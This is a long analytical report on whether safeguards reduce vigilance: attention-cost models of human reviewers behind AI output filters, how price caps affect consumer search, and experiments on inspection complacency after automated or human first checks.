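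In the last experiment, students judged whether the number of red balls was above or below a cut-off, and they made more mistakes when the number was close to it. The constant-price model instead predicts equal accuracy at every distance, since the payoffs are the same. It also treats all bad outputs as equally easy to recognise. If a filter removes the blatant ones and leaves only those that look almost right, these will take more effort to find, and the reviewer may stop sooner than the formula predicts.

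### Other ways to price attention

Dean and Neligh looked for cost functions that fitted the rewards experiment better. Two did about equally well, but they have opposite implications for filters.

The first, generalized entropy, replaces ordinary entropy with a more flexible measure of uncertainty. It belongs to a family of cost functions under which posteriors remain locally invariant, a property that Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022) treat as a basic axiom in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*. The threshold would differ from the one in the formula, but the offset would still be more or less complete as long as the reviewer kept reading.

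The second calculates effort by raising the total amount of information to a power, so each further unit takes more effort than the last. The first glance takes almost no effort, so the reviewer never stops looking completely. When a filter removes some of the faults, the reviewer needs less information and each further unit takes less effort, so it is worth looking harder for the faults that remain.

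The experiment with changing probabilities should help to choose between them, but its results were almost evenly split. A rising price best described 43% of participants. Another 45% fitted either a constant price or generalized entropy, both of which imply a full offset. The rest were closest to not looking at all.

The next table repeats the filter example with four kinds of cost. Without a filter, the first three give the same result. The rising price has an exponent of 4.23, Dean and Neligh's estimate from the rewards experiment. The third row assumes a fixed capacity for attention, as Sims did, so the reviewer uses all of it whenever there is anything left to learn. In the last row, the reviewer pays 25 cents to read an output in full and then knows for certain whether it is bad.

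| What attention costs | No filter | 50% filter | 70% filter | 80% filter | 95% filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant price per unit of information | 26 | 26 | 26 | 20 | 5 |
| Rising price | 26 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free up to a fixed capacity | 26 | under 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed price per full reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 5 |

The figures are the number of bad outputs, out of 100, that get out. With a 50% filter, a constant price completely offsets the filter's benefit, while under a rising price or fixed capacity far fewer bad outputs get out. The laboratory evidence counts against the fixed-capacity version, because the students learned more when the reward rose, which people with a fixed capacity could not have done. The rising-price version is harder to dismiss.

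However, the second and third rows probably make real reviewing look easier than it is. They measure effort by the fall in entropy, and rare faults contribute little entropy, so finding them seems to take little effort. A lawyer checking contracts for a harmful clause has to read each contract whether one in 100 contains such a clause or one in 500. More generally, Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2022) show in *Experimental Cost of Information* that measuring effort by how much beliefs change is often inconsistent with measuring it by the investigation a person actually carries out.

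The last row is closer to the lawyer's position, and there a filter can increase the number of bad outputs that get out even when the reviewer knows exactly how good it is. With no filter, reading all 10,000 outputs costs $2,500 and prevents $10,000 of losses, so the reviewer reads everything and catches every bad output. Behind the 80% filter, reading the remaining 9,920 outputs would cost $2,480 and prevent only $2,000 of losses, so the reviewer stops reading and 20 bad outputs get out. The total cost still falls from $2,500 to $2,000, so stopping is the right decision by the reviewer's own standards.

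### When is less checking complacency?

A manager can't tell from the catch rate alone whether a reviewer is complacent. Behind the 70% filter, the reviewer's catch rate falls from 74% to 12%, and a manager who measured it might well call that complacency. In the constant-price example, the manager would be wrong, because closer reading would cost more than it saved. But if the filter really caught only half the bad outputs, the best catch rate would be 47%, and a reviewer who caught 12% would be complacent.

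Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people work with machines, argued in 2000 that operators who monitor an automated system less are complacent only if they check it less often than is optimal. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they also warned that calling operators complacent blames them for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". A reviewer who stops reading because a filter's maker exaggerated its catch rate is checking too little, but the maker deserves much of the blame.

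Researchers have tried to apply this standard to a flight simulation in which people did several tasks at once while automation handled one of them. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated how often an ideal operator would look at each task, then compared this with data from earlier experiments. People with consistently reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the ideal, but they improved with time, whereas growing complacency would have made them worse. The best rate of looking in that model did not depend on how reliable the automation was, although in the filter example reliability can decide whether the reviewer should look at all. Whether someone is judged complacent can therefore depend on which model of ideal monitoring the researcher chooses.

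## Can a price cap leave buyers worse off because they stop searching?

When shoppers stop comparing prices, the prices themselves can change, because sellers consider how many of their customers are likely to look elsewhere. If a price cap leads enough buyers to stop searching, everyone may end up paying more than before the cap. AI filters differ in this respect, since a human reviewer who reads less closely does not change the filter or the outputs that pass it.

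Fershtman and Fishman (1994), in *The 'perverse' effects of wage and price controls in search markets*, showed that when buyers face search costs, a price cap can leave them worse off because they stop searching. By the same reasoning, a minimum wage can lower wages where workers must search for employers. Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou (2008), in *Consumer protection and the incentive to become informed*, found that a cap may raise prices both for buyers who search and for those who don't.

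The argument is that a cap removes the highest prices and so reduces price dispersion, the differences between what sellers charge for the same thing. Buyers then save less by looking for a cheaper seller, so fewer of them look. Sellers lose fewer customers when they charge more, so they raise their prices, though not above the cap. Armstrong (2011), in *Economic Models of Consumer Protection Policies*, compares this with drivers who take less care to lock their cars because they expect insurance to compensate them fully for theft. But buyers who stop comparing prices also harm other buyers, because their searching helped keep prices down for everyone.

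### Two sellers and one product

The last step can outweigh the first, as in the following example. Its figures are newly calculated from a standard model, not taken from a published study.

Two shops sell the same product, which costs them nothing to supply and is worth 100 to every buyer. Each buyer gets a free quote from one of the shops, chosen at random, and can get the other shop's quote at a search cost of 7.06. A share *q* of buyers get both quotes and take the lower one. The rest buy from the shop that gave them the free quote. The highest price a shop can charge is *m*, which is 100 without a cap.

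The shops are identical, but they won't settle on the same price. If both charged 50, either could cut its price to 49 and win all the buyers who compare prices. Yet neither wants to cut its price to zero, because it can still sell at 100 to buyers who have seen only its own price. So each shop varies its price unpredictably, as if it held sales on irregular dates. Burdett and Judd (1983) showed in *Equilibrium Price Dispersion* that prices can differ like this even when all buyers are identical and rational, and all sellers are too.

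A shop charging *m* sells only to its half of the buyers who don't compare. Any lower price *p* that it sometimes charges must bring in the same revenue on average, or the shop would stop using it:

*p* × [(1 − *q*)/2 + *q* × (chance that the other shop charges more than *p*)] = *m*(1 − *q*)/2.

This equation determines how often each price appears. Averaging over all the prices, a buyer with one quote pays

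*m*(1 − *q*)/(2*q*) × ln((1 + *q*)/(1 − *q*)),

and a second quote saves

*m*(1 − *q*)/*q* × [ln((1 + *q*)/(1 − *q*))/(2*q*) − 1].

Without a cap, the market is in balance when 90% of buyers compare two quotes. Prices range from about 5 to 100, but half of them are below 10. A buyer who gets one quote pays 16.4 on average. A buyer who gets two pays 9.3 on average plus the search cost of 7.06, which also comes to 16.4, so nobody gains by switching.

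Suppose the state now caps the price at 75.7. If 90% of buyers kept comparing, every price would fall by about a quarter, and a buyer with one quote would pay 12.4 on average. But the saving from a second quote would also fall by a quarter, from 7.06 to 5.35, which is less than the quote costs. Some buyers therefore stop comparing. Prices rise and spread out again until a second quote saves 7.06, which happens when 80% of buyers compare. A buyer with one quote then pays 20.8 on average. The cap has raised what buyers spend by 27%, even though it cut the highest price by a quarter.

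| Cap | Buyers who compare | Average price after comparing | Average spending per buyer, search included | Sellers' revenue per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9.3 | 16.4 | 10.0 |
| 75.7 | 80% | 13.7 | 20.8 | 15.1 |
| 70 | 73% | 17.2 | 24.3 | 19.1 |
| 60 | 0% | – | 60 | 60 |
| 15 | 0% | – | 15 | 15 |

With a cap below about 68, a second quote cannot save as much as 7.06, whatever share of buyers compare. So at a cap of 60, nobody searches and both shops charge 60. Lowering the cap further lowers the price by the same amount, but buyers spend less than they did without a cap only if the cap is below 16.4.

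*Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2014) gives an example with a slightly lower search cost, 5% of the product's value. A cap at half the maximum price reduces the share of buyers who compare prices from about 95% to 74%, and average spending rises from about 10% of the product's value to 17%. *Competition for Imperfect Consumers* (Vickers, 2021) gives the same example and adds that sellers' profit doubles.

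### When nobody was searching anyway

The market can also settle into a much worse state for buyers, in which none of them compare prices and both shops charge the maximum. Since the prices are then identical, no buyer has a reason to start comparing. This can happen at any level of the cap, or with no cap at all. Economists associate this outcome with a 1971 paper by Peter Diamond.

A cap of 60 helps buyers in such a market by cutting what they pay from 100 to 60, or by 40%. It can't hurt them by discouraging search, because searching wasn't saving them money. In a competitive market, the same cap almost quadruples what buyers spend.

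A cap can also make it easier for a market to fall from the good state into the bad one. When few buyers compare, shops mostly charge close to the maximum, so a second quote saves little. In the example, comparison dies out if the share of buyers who compare drops below about 28% without a cap, or below about 44% with the cap of 75.7. A temporary disturbance, such as a few months in which people avoid visiting several shops, could therefore do lasting damage more easily under the cap. However, Armstrong points out that buyers who enjoy shopping around can keep the market out of the bad state if there are enough of them.

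### Why the harm is certain under some conditions

The two-seller result holds more generally. Armstrong states a theorem for markets in which some buyers searched before the cap: if all buyers have the same search cost, and the cap is loose enough to leave some differences between prices, the cap harms every buyer.

Vickers's explanation is that the average saving from searching must equal its cost as long as some buyers search and some don't. In the example, buyers who compare pay 43% less than the others when 90% of buyers compare, but only 34% less when 80% do. The saving has to be 7.06 in both cases, so the price paid by a buyer with one quote must rise from 16.4 (7.06 / 0.43) to 20.8 (7.06 / 0.34).

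If the share of buyers who compare stays the same, the cap lowers all prices in the same proportion, so it changes these percentages only by changing how many people compare. When fewer people compare, the percentage saving is smaller, and searching is then worthwhile only if prices are higher.

The conclusion may not hold if search costs differ between buyers, a variation Vickers calls "wholly realistic". Buyers who find searching most troublesome stop first. Those who continue have lower search costs, so a smaller saving is enough to keep them looking, and prices need not rise. Suppose, at the extreme, that 80% of buyers compare for free on a website and the other 20% never compare. A cap of 75.7 then changes no buyer's behaviour, and the average price falls from 27.5 to 20.8 for buyers who don't compare and from 18.1 to 13.7 for those who do. Real markets lie somewhere between this case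 and the theorem's.

A price cap can hurt buyers without hurting society as a whole. In the two-seller example, the cap of 75.7 costs the average buyer 4.4 and brings the sellers 5.1. The difference of 0.7 is saved search effort. An economist who valued sellers' profits and buyers' money equally would call this a small improvement, but a government that caps prices usually means to help buyers.

### When a cap makes buyers compare more

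In the models so far, a product has one price, and buyers can see it once they have the quote. Many products also have features that buyers overlook or can't check. A phone contract has a monthly fee that everyone notices and charges for extra data that few people read about. A shopper can see the price of food but not whether it is safe.

Heidhues, Johnen and Kőszegi (2021), in *Browsing versus Studying*, argue that capping such secondary features can have the opposite effect on search. In their model, at least two firms sell the same product, and each splits its price into a headline price and an additional price. A buyer sees one firm's headline price without effort and then has enough attention to learn either that firm's additional price ("studying") or another firm's headline price ("browsing"). Some buyers, perhaps very few, always browse.

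In an invented example, a phone contract costs 40 to supply and is worth 100 to every buyer. The paper's first proposition implies that without regulation anyone who buys pays 100, perhaps as a headline price of 70 and additional charges of 30. A firm that cut its headline price to 60 would attract nobody, because buyers would suspect that it had raised the charges to match. To buy safely, they must study the contract in front of them, which leaves them no attention for a rival's offer, so each firm can charge as if it had no competitors.

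Now the state caps the additional charges at 35. This lowers prices even though the cap is higher than what firms were charging, because a buyer who sees a headline price of 64 now knows that the total can't exceed 99 and can browse safely. Firms can therefore win customers with lower headline prices, and they undercut one another until the total reaches the cost of 40. They then charge a headline price of 5 and the full 35 in additional charges. The second proposition is that when a cap covers the additional price, buyers pay no more than the product costs to supply.

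The third proposition concerns a cap on the total price. If the state caps it at 80, buyers pay 80 and save only the 20 that the state took off the price. A firm can still offset a low headline price with high charges, so buyers must still study and firms still don't compete. To bring the price down to 40, the state would have to know the firms' costs and change the cap whenever those costs changed. The state doesn't need to know the costs if it caps the additional price instead.

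This third result also differs from the harmful case, where a cap on the total price weakened competition, because here there was no competition to weaken. The same policy can therefore raise prices, lower them a little or lower them a lot, depending on how buyers used their attention before the cap.

Heidhues and colleagues don't believe that a very loose cap would work so well in practice. It can only work that well if firms can offset high charges with low headline prices. If the cap on charges were 50 and no firm could set a headline price below zero, buyers would pay at least 50, not 40. If the cap were far above what the contract is worth, buyers would again have to read the small print to protect themselves.

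The central assumption, that people who study more must browse less, also lacks direct evidence, as Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge. They cite several studies in which people looked at a few offers and then abruptly stopped, although others were easy to find. This fits the idea that each further comparison is more tiring than the last. The policy result doesn't depend on this idea, however. In a second version of the model, buyers can't choose what to look at. They know everything about one firm, perhaps because they have used it for years, but only the headline prices of others. A cap on additional charges can still produce full competition, because it makes unfamiliar firms safe to buy from.

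The strictness of the cap matters more when the hidden feature does more damage than it saves the seller. Suppose safe food costs 40 to produce and is worth 100 to the buyer. An unknown trader can save 20 by cutting corners, but each unit saved does three units of harm to the buyer. Competition among such traders brings their price down to 20, so with 60 in expected harm, their food costs the buyer 80 in total. A trusted shop selling safe food can then also charge up to 80. If inspectors make sure that nobody cuts corners by more than 10, the unknown traders' price rises to 30 and the expected harm falls to 30, so the trusted shop can charge only 60. Its shoppers save 20, even though their food was already safe.

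### Certificates and legal limits

A government could instead certify good products and leave the others on sale. Heidhues and colleagues argue that this would usually help less. In their model, firms already disclose the relevant information truthfully, but buyers lack the attention to take it in, and a certificate describing a product's fees and features gives them one more thing to read.

A simple seal of approval takes less effort and can be the right choice, for instance with organic food. But shoppers still have to look for the seal on each product, which adds up over many products, and the supply chain must keep certified and uncertified goods apart. If nearly everyone wants the certified version, as with safe food, it is simpler to ban the rest. Private certifiers may also overlook things that buyers care about, or accept payments to help firms hide them, so a careful buyer has to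 study the certifier as well.

Heidhues and colleagues say that a legal limit saves buyers attention only if they know it exists and believe that someone enforces it, though they need not understand the details. These conditions are demanding, given that Israeli shoppers often could not tell which foods had regulated prices. Heidhues and colleagues therefore recommend broad rules that are easier to understand than the practices they govern.

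European Union law on unfair contract terms comes close to this. It restricts surprising and one-sided terms in standard consumer contracts but does not require the overall price to be fair. The second and third propositions support this approach, even though buyers care about the whole deal.

But it can be hard to tell a term from a price. In Britain, the Office of Fair Trading tried to use the rules to challenge bank charges for unauthorised overdrafts. According to Vickers, who had earlier worked at the agency, these charges were typically £20 to £25 per item and brought in about 30% of banks' revenue from current accounts in 2006. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the charges were part of the price of the account, so the agency could not challenge their level as unfair. Yet they looked like a clear example of a secondary feature, because most customers never paid them and many who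 did were unaware that they had gone over their limit. Regulators later required banks to send text alerts, and in 2019 they announced rules that banned fixed overdraft fees.

### Health insurance in Massachusetts

Heidhues and colleagues' best evidence comes from the Massachusetts health insurance exchange, a state-run marketplace for private insurance. Before 2010, insurers there had wide freedom to design their plans. Two plans could have the same actuarial value, meaning they covered the same share of an average customer's medical costs, but cover a particular illness very differently. A patient with diabetes might pay $960 a year under one plan and $4,383 under another. People in focus groups worried about such gaps in cover.

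A 2010 reform set minimum levels of cover and made the basic financial terms of comparable plans more alike. The economists Ericson and Starc found that customers then responded more to the plans' financial terms, chose more generous plans and became more willing to switch between insurers. This suggests that guarantees don't always make people pay less attention.

But the exchange also redesigned the website on which people compared plans. Ericson and Starc ran an experiment to separate the effects of the two changes and concluded that both mattered. Customers did not become more sensitive to premiums, the regular payments for their insurance, and Heidhues and colleagues found no direct evidence that insurers competed harder. The study therefore supports the claim that limits on hidden features can lead people to compare more, but it does not show the fall in prices that the model predicts.

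### Spare attention can protect buyers elsewhere

Time saved on one product may also be useful in another market. *Consumer Protection in Economies with Limited Attention* (Heidhues, Johnen and Kőszegi, 2025) extends its model to many markets. There, consumers must study a product before buying it in an unregulated market but can buy safely without studying in a regulated one.

Suppose a consumer faces ten markets but only has enough attention to check four. With no regulation, the consumer buys in four markets and pays the monopoly price in each. If the state regulates three markets, the consumer can buy in those without checking and check four others, and so buys in seven. If the state regulates six, the consumer buys in all ten, still at monopoly prices.

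Regulating a seventh market has a much larger effect, because only three markets then need checking and the consumer has one check to spare. If a firm in a regulated market charged too much, the consumer could use that check to look at its rival. This threat brings prices down to cost in all seven regulated markets. Regulating an eighth market gives the consumer two spare checks, enough to find and study a rival's product in an unregulated market, so prices fall to cost in all ten markets.

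In the model's equilibrium, consumers never use their spare checks, but they can safely skip them only as long as they are able to make them. A researcher who found that people hardly looked at regulated products might conclude that regulation had made them careless, when the opposite is true in the model. The paper presents this as a reply to the common complaint that a "nanny state" stops people from learning to protect themselves, though it accepts that very inefficient regulation could have that effect.

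The result depends on consumers being ready to use their spare attention as soon as a firm raises its price. People who have stopped looking may not notice the increase. In the model, consumers avoid this problem because they see one firm's headline price in every market for free.

### Credit cards

American credit cards in the 1980s are the best-known case of a price ceiling that may have raised prices. Many states limited the interest rate that card companies could charge. In the data from Knittel and Stango's 2001 working paper, most companies faced such a ceiling, and well over half charged exactly the ceiling rate. In *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, Knittel and Stango (2003) concluded that many could have charged less. In their view, the ceiling gave companies an obvious rate to settle on without an agreement, which is called tacit collusion. Tacit collusion was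 widespread in the early 1980s but became harder to sustain as the market grew more national.

Armstrong points out that, for much of the period from 1979 to 1989, average rates were higher in states with a ceiling than in states without one, and he suggests that reduced search could be another explanation. The data he cites can't show whether he is right, because states with ceilings may have differed in other ways. But the large number of companies charging exactly the ceiling fits his explanation poorly if some borrowers were still comparing cards. In the two-seller model with some search, shops charge a range of prices below the cap and almost never the cap itself. Most companies would charge the ceiling only if nobody was searching, and in that case lifting it would have raised rates.

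*Regulatory Interventions in Consumer Financial Markets* (Galenianos and Gavazza, 2022) fits a model of the American credit card market to data from before the 2008 financial crisis and uses it to predict the effects of caps on interest rates. In the fitted model, lenders send each borrower about 2.8 offers on average, but borrowers examine only about 0.7. They examine so few in the model because the effort of examining one offer is equivalent to losing about $190.

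The table shows the predicted change in consumer surplus, which is the value borrowers get from their loans beyond what the loans cost. Subprime borrowers have the lowest credit scores and super-prime borrowers the highest.

| Cap on interest rate | Subprime | Near-prime | Prime | Super-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.5% | +14% | +23% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | +19% | +34% | +6% | 0 |
| 22.5% | +15% | +35% | +16% | −3% |

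Most groups of borrowers gain from most of the caps, largely at the lenders' expense. With the 25% cap, lenders' profits from subprime and near-prime borrowers fall by about half. The borrowers most eager for a loan examine fewer offers, as the harmful case predicts. But lower rates make loans more attractive to people who had barely thought one worthwhile, and they examine more offers. On average, borrowers put more effort into examining offers.

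Super-prime borrowers under the 22.5% cap are the exception. They already paid an average of 16.5%, so the cap affected only the few highest rates. It narrowed the differences between offers but did little to lower rates directly. These borrowers then searched less, and their average rate rose by about 2%, to roughly 16.8%. Lenders' profits from them also rose by 2%.

These predictions come from a model, not from measurements after a real cap. Galenianos and Gavazza say the predictions broadly agree with research on a 2009 American law that banned fees for exceeding a card's credit limit. Borrowers gained from that law and lenders' profits fell. But the ban covered a secondary fee, so it is better evidence for Heidhues and colleagues' argument than for the benefits of capping the main interest rate.

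### Supermarkets in Uruguay

In May 2020, two months after Uruguay's first case of Covid-19, several supermarket chains there agreed to limit the prices of selected groceries for three months. In *The Welfare Effects of Price Caps in Search Markets*, Paz y Miño and Weiergraeber studied daily prices in the capital, Montevideo, from February to October. During the agreement, the capped products became about 3% to 4.5% cheaper relative to other products.

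About 90% of shoppers looked at only one shop before the caps, 93.5% while the caps were in force, and 90% again afterwards. Paz y Miño and Weiergraeber estimated that without the caps, shoppers' surplus would have been about 35% lower if search had stayed the same. More searching would have recovered about 3 points, making the total loss 32%. The decline in search under the caps therefore offset a little under a tenth of their benefit, whereas in the theorem the offset is always more than the whole benefit.

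The researchers inferred how many shops people had compared from the pattern of prices, without observing shoppers directly, and their model assumes a particular link between the two. The averages also come from different numbers of local markets, 65 before the pandemic and 91 during the caps, so part of the small rise could reflect which markets the researchers could analyse. A voluntary three-month cap may also change people's habits less than a permanent one.

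The figures suggest that the harm was small because most shoppers in Montevideo were not comparing prices before the caps and so had little searching to give up. Roughly 10% compared, whereas in the two-seller model with equal search costs, a stable market has either no buyers who compare or more than about 63%. Shoppers therefore probably differed a good deal in how troublesome they found searching.

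### Energy tariffs in Britain

British households can choose their energy supplier, but many stay on expensive default tariffs. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority, the competition regulator, estimated that households were overpaying by £1.4 billion to £2 billion a year because too few of them shopped around. In 2019 the government capped default tariffs and said this would save households about £75 to £100 a year. Critics had warned that the cap would narrow the differences between tariffs and give people less reason to switch.

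At first this did not seem to happen. In *The challenge of removing a mistaken price cap* (2021), the economist Stephen Littlechild argues that falling wholesale prices had hidden the effect, and that the cap reduced price differences and switching more than people had realised. He also disputes the regulator's estimate of the harm to customers. He is a committed opponent of the cap, but his explanation is reasonable. When wholesale prices fall, suppliers can offer new customers deals well below the cap, so switching can still save money.

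Switching had fallen sharply once before, without a cap. About 16% of customers changed supplier in 2005 and 20% in 2008, but only 10% by 2013. During those years the energy regulator, Ofgem, restricted certain price differences between customers, limited doorstep selling and announced plans to limit each supplier to four simple tariffs. Littlechild blames these measures for the fall, and switching recovered after Ofgem withdrew some of them. This fits the idea that people switch less when there is less to gain, though households may also have switched less because fewer salespeople came to the door.

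A fall in switching under the cap would not by itself show that households paid more. In the search models, a cap that harms buyers raises sellers' profits. According to Littlechild, however, the cap also made the industry unprofitable and drove some suppliers out. Households then had fewer suppliers to choose from, but suppliers that were losing money are unlikely to have been exploiting customers who had stopped looking.

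### What decides between the two cases?

Whether a cap helps or harms buyers depends mostly on what it covers. It can harm them if it covers the price they were comparing, because they then gain less from comparing. It can help if it covers something they had to check before they could safely compare anything else. British energy customers may need both kinds of protection. In a 2018 Ofgem survey cited by Heidhues and colleagues, 65% thought that switching supplier was risky because they might face unexpected costs, double billing or an interrupted supply. A guarantee against double billing should make people more willing to switch, whereas a cap on the tariff gives them less to gain by switching.

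Whether a cap on the price itself hurts buyers depends a lot on how many were comparing prices beforehand. The cap can do so much damage in the two-seller example because 90% of buyers compare at the start. In Montevideo about 10% did, and in the credit card model borrowers examined less than one offer each. Both studies found that buyers gained overall. Governments tend to cap prices where they believe people are not shopping around, so the conditions for serious harm may be uncommon where caps exist. The danger is greater when a government extends a cap to customers who were already getting good deals, like the super-prime borrowers.

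The harm to buyers also depends on the level of the cap. In the two-seller example, a cap just below 100 would do little harm. The harm grows as the cap is lowered and is greatest just below about 68, where buyers stop searching altogether. A cap close to the sellers' costs protects buyers even if none of them search, but if it is set too low, some sellers will leave the market.

The theory suggests that a filter's effect on people who check AI outputs may depend on which faults it covers and how they use the time it saves. A reliable search for passwords left in code could free a programmer to check whether the program calculates tax correctly, much as a limit on hidden fees frees a buyer to compare offers. A filter that looks for the same tax errors as the programmer gives the programmer less reason to check for them. When buyers search less, sellers charge high prices more often, but a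 programmer who checks less would not make the remaining errors more common unless the AI system's developers also responded to the reduced checking.

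## Do people inspect less carefully after a machine has inspected?

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) is the closest experiment to a human reviewer checking after an automated filter. In it, 42 students looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in pictures of circuit boards. Twenty-two worked alone. The other 20 thought a robot arm had inspected each board before them, and they saw red marks where it had supposedly found a defect. They had to find any defects the robot had missed and remove any wrong marks.

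The researchers had placed the marks themselves, and the robot had inspected nothing. Everyone saw the same 320 pictures, which contained 96 defects. The marks showed every defect in the first three quarters of the session but left out five in the last quarter, which gave the robot a catch rate of 94.8%. People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups faced the same five defects, so the difficulty of those defects can't explain the gap.

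The pictures of the boards started out blurred, and participants sharpened one small square at a time by moving the mouse over it, which let the researchers record where they searched and for how long. The robot group uncovered about as much of each picture as the other group, roughly 90%. Both groups sped up at a similar rate, from about 19 seconds a picture at the start to 11 at the end. Afterwards, both groups said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the result.

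People in the robot group seem to have moved the square over defects without noticing them. Cymek and colleagues cite similar findings from earlier studies. In one, people working with an automated assistant opened the information that would have exposed its mistake, but missed the mistake and had no idea what the information had been. In another, most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not realise that the mode was wrong for the situation. A manager who checked only how long reviewers kept a document open, or whether they scrolled to the end, would miss lapses like these.

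The mouse records measure attention only indirectly, however. A participant might have noticed a faint scratch but decided that it couldn't matter because the robot hadn't marked it. The experiment can't distinguish this change of judgement from a lapse of attention. The result is also statistically fragile. The paper gives a 2.9% probability that chance alone would produce such a gap, but this figure appears to count only gaps in the direction the researchers expected. Counting both directions raises it to 6% or 7%.

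Even taken at face value, the loss of care was small compared with the robot's help. People working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects, so they missed about 19. If people in the robot group left the correct marks in place, they missed fewer than two. If they had been as careful as people working alone, they would have missed about 0.8. The loss of care therefore cancelled about 5% of the robot's benefit.

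### When the first checker is a person

The researchers had expected people to make less effort because of social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a team than alone. People do this with human partners too. In an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022), participants did three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant, including checking the quality of the products. Some checked alone, while others checked second and could see the results of a first checker who rarely made a mistake. According to *Lean back or lean in?*, the second checkers checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining faults.

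In a companion experiment, the second checker could not see the first checker's results, and the researchers found no loafing. In both experiments, pairs still found more faults than a person working alone.

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) repeated the comparison but gave participants only one task. They searched grainy pictures, designed to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. Second inspectors saw correct marks for the first three quarters of the session, then had to find all nine remaining targets without them. They found 3.05 on average, while people working alone found 3.21, a difference well within the range of chance.

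Second inspectors spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each picture, people working alone spent 7.6, and first inspectors spent 8.9. Most of the gap between first and second inspectors therefore came from first inspectors taking longer than solo workers, perhaps because they knew a colleague would see their results. With only 19 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest amount of loafing. Cymek suggests that loafing may be more likely when people have several tasks, because their workload is higher.

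### Sharing the job

When a machine inspects first, the person who inspects second shares the job with it, the machine builds up a record of being right, and the remaining faults are rarer. Separate experiments have shown that each of these changes can make people miss more faults.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) isolated the effect of sharing the job. Participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone. As a result, two people together did no better than one. When participants with a partner expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pair found more failures than one person.

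Trust in the automation can't explain the difference between these groups, because only the partner and the expected feedback changed. Sharing the job may explain less of the circuit board result, because people working after the robot said they felt responsible, though people don't always know or admit that they are trying less hard.

### Getting used to a reliable machine

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the system had missed.

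This happened whether the constant share was high or low, so steadiness seems to have mattered as well as quality. The price of milk, which the Israeli shoppers lost track of, also hardly ever changed. But when participants only had to watch the system, they noticed its failures very well, and its record made no difference. Like Cymek's experiments, this suggests that people neglect a check mainly when something else needs their attention. It doesn't show whether they were wrong to do so, which depends on how much checking would have been worthwhile.

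### Rare faults are easier to miss

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants worked without a machine or partner, looking for tools among overlapping objects in a task resembling baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. People who rarely find anything give up sooner and answer that nothing is there, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect.

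In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found a similar effect among email users. Participants in a simulated office job each handled 300 emails, of which 20%, 5% or 1% were attacks. An attack was significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because the more attacks an automated defence removes, the more likely people are to fall for each remaining one. Each person in the 1% group received only three attacks, so individual results for that group are imprecise.

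An AI safety filter also makes faults rarer. In the example at the start of the report, the filter reduced bad outputs from one in 100 to about one in 500. Reviewers could therefore miss a larger share of the remaining faults even if they didn't trust the filter or know it existed. Telling them not to rely on the filter would not prevent this, because the cause is how rarely they find a fault.

The low-prevalence effect is another possible explanation for the circuit-board result. The students working alone had 24 defects to find in every batch of 80 pictures. Those working after the robot had no defects left to find in the first 240 pictures and five in the last 80. They may have missed more because they had stopped expecting to find unmarked defects, whatever they thought of the robot.

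But people can miss a larger share of faults after a filter and still let fewer through. Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 bags contain a forbidden tool. People who miss 7% of them let 350 through. If a filter first removes 4,950 of the 5,000, about 1% of the remaining bags contain a tool, and people who miss 30% of those let 15 through. If they still missed only 7%, they would let through three or four. The low-prevalence effect therefore roughly quadruples the number that get through, but that is still more than 95% fewer than without the filter. A weaker filter could be worse than no filter if people's catch rate fell sharply after only a slight drop in the number of faults, but nothing in these experiments suggests such a sudden fall.

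### When the computer misses a cancer

Radiologists have used computer-aided detection for decades. The software marks spots on a mammogram that might be cancer, and a human reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In a British trial, 50 readers examined 180 cases both with and without the software. The software had no significant effect on the share of cancers they recalled or the share of healthy women they correctly did not recall.

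Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, wanted to estimate how often readers miss a cancer that the software has also missed. The original trial had too few such cancers, so they assembled 60 new cases. Thirty of these were cancers, including 20 chosen because the software had failed to mark them correctly. Twenty readers from the original trial examined the cases with the software's marks. They recalled so few of the patients with cancer for further tests that the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine the same cases without the marks, to find out whether the cancers were just hard to see.

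| Cancers in the test | Recalled without the software | Recalled with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 marked correctly | 90% | 81% |
| 11 with marks only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| 9 with no marks | 46% | 21% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram even to experts who knew where to look. If those six are excluded, the figures for unmarked cancers are 54% without the software and 33% with it, which is still a large gap.

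The rarity of cancers can't explain the 21-point difference, because both groups saw the same cases and half of them were cancers. But the researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers who had the software also recalled somewhat fewer of the cancers it marked correctly, where it should have helped, though that difference could be chance. If they were 9 points less likely to recall any given cancer for reasons unrelated to the missing marks, the absence of those marks would account for about 12 of the 21 points.

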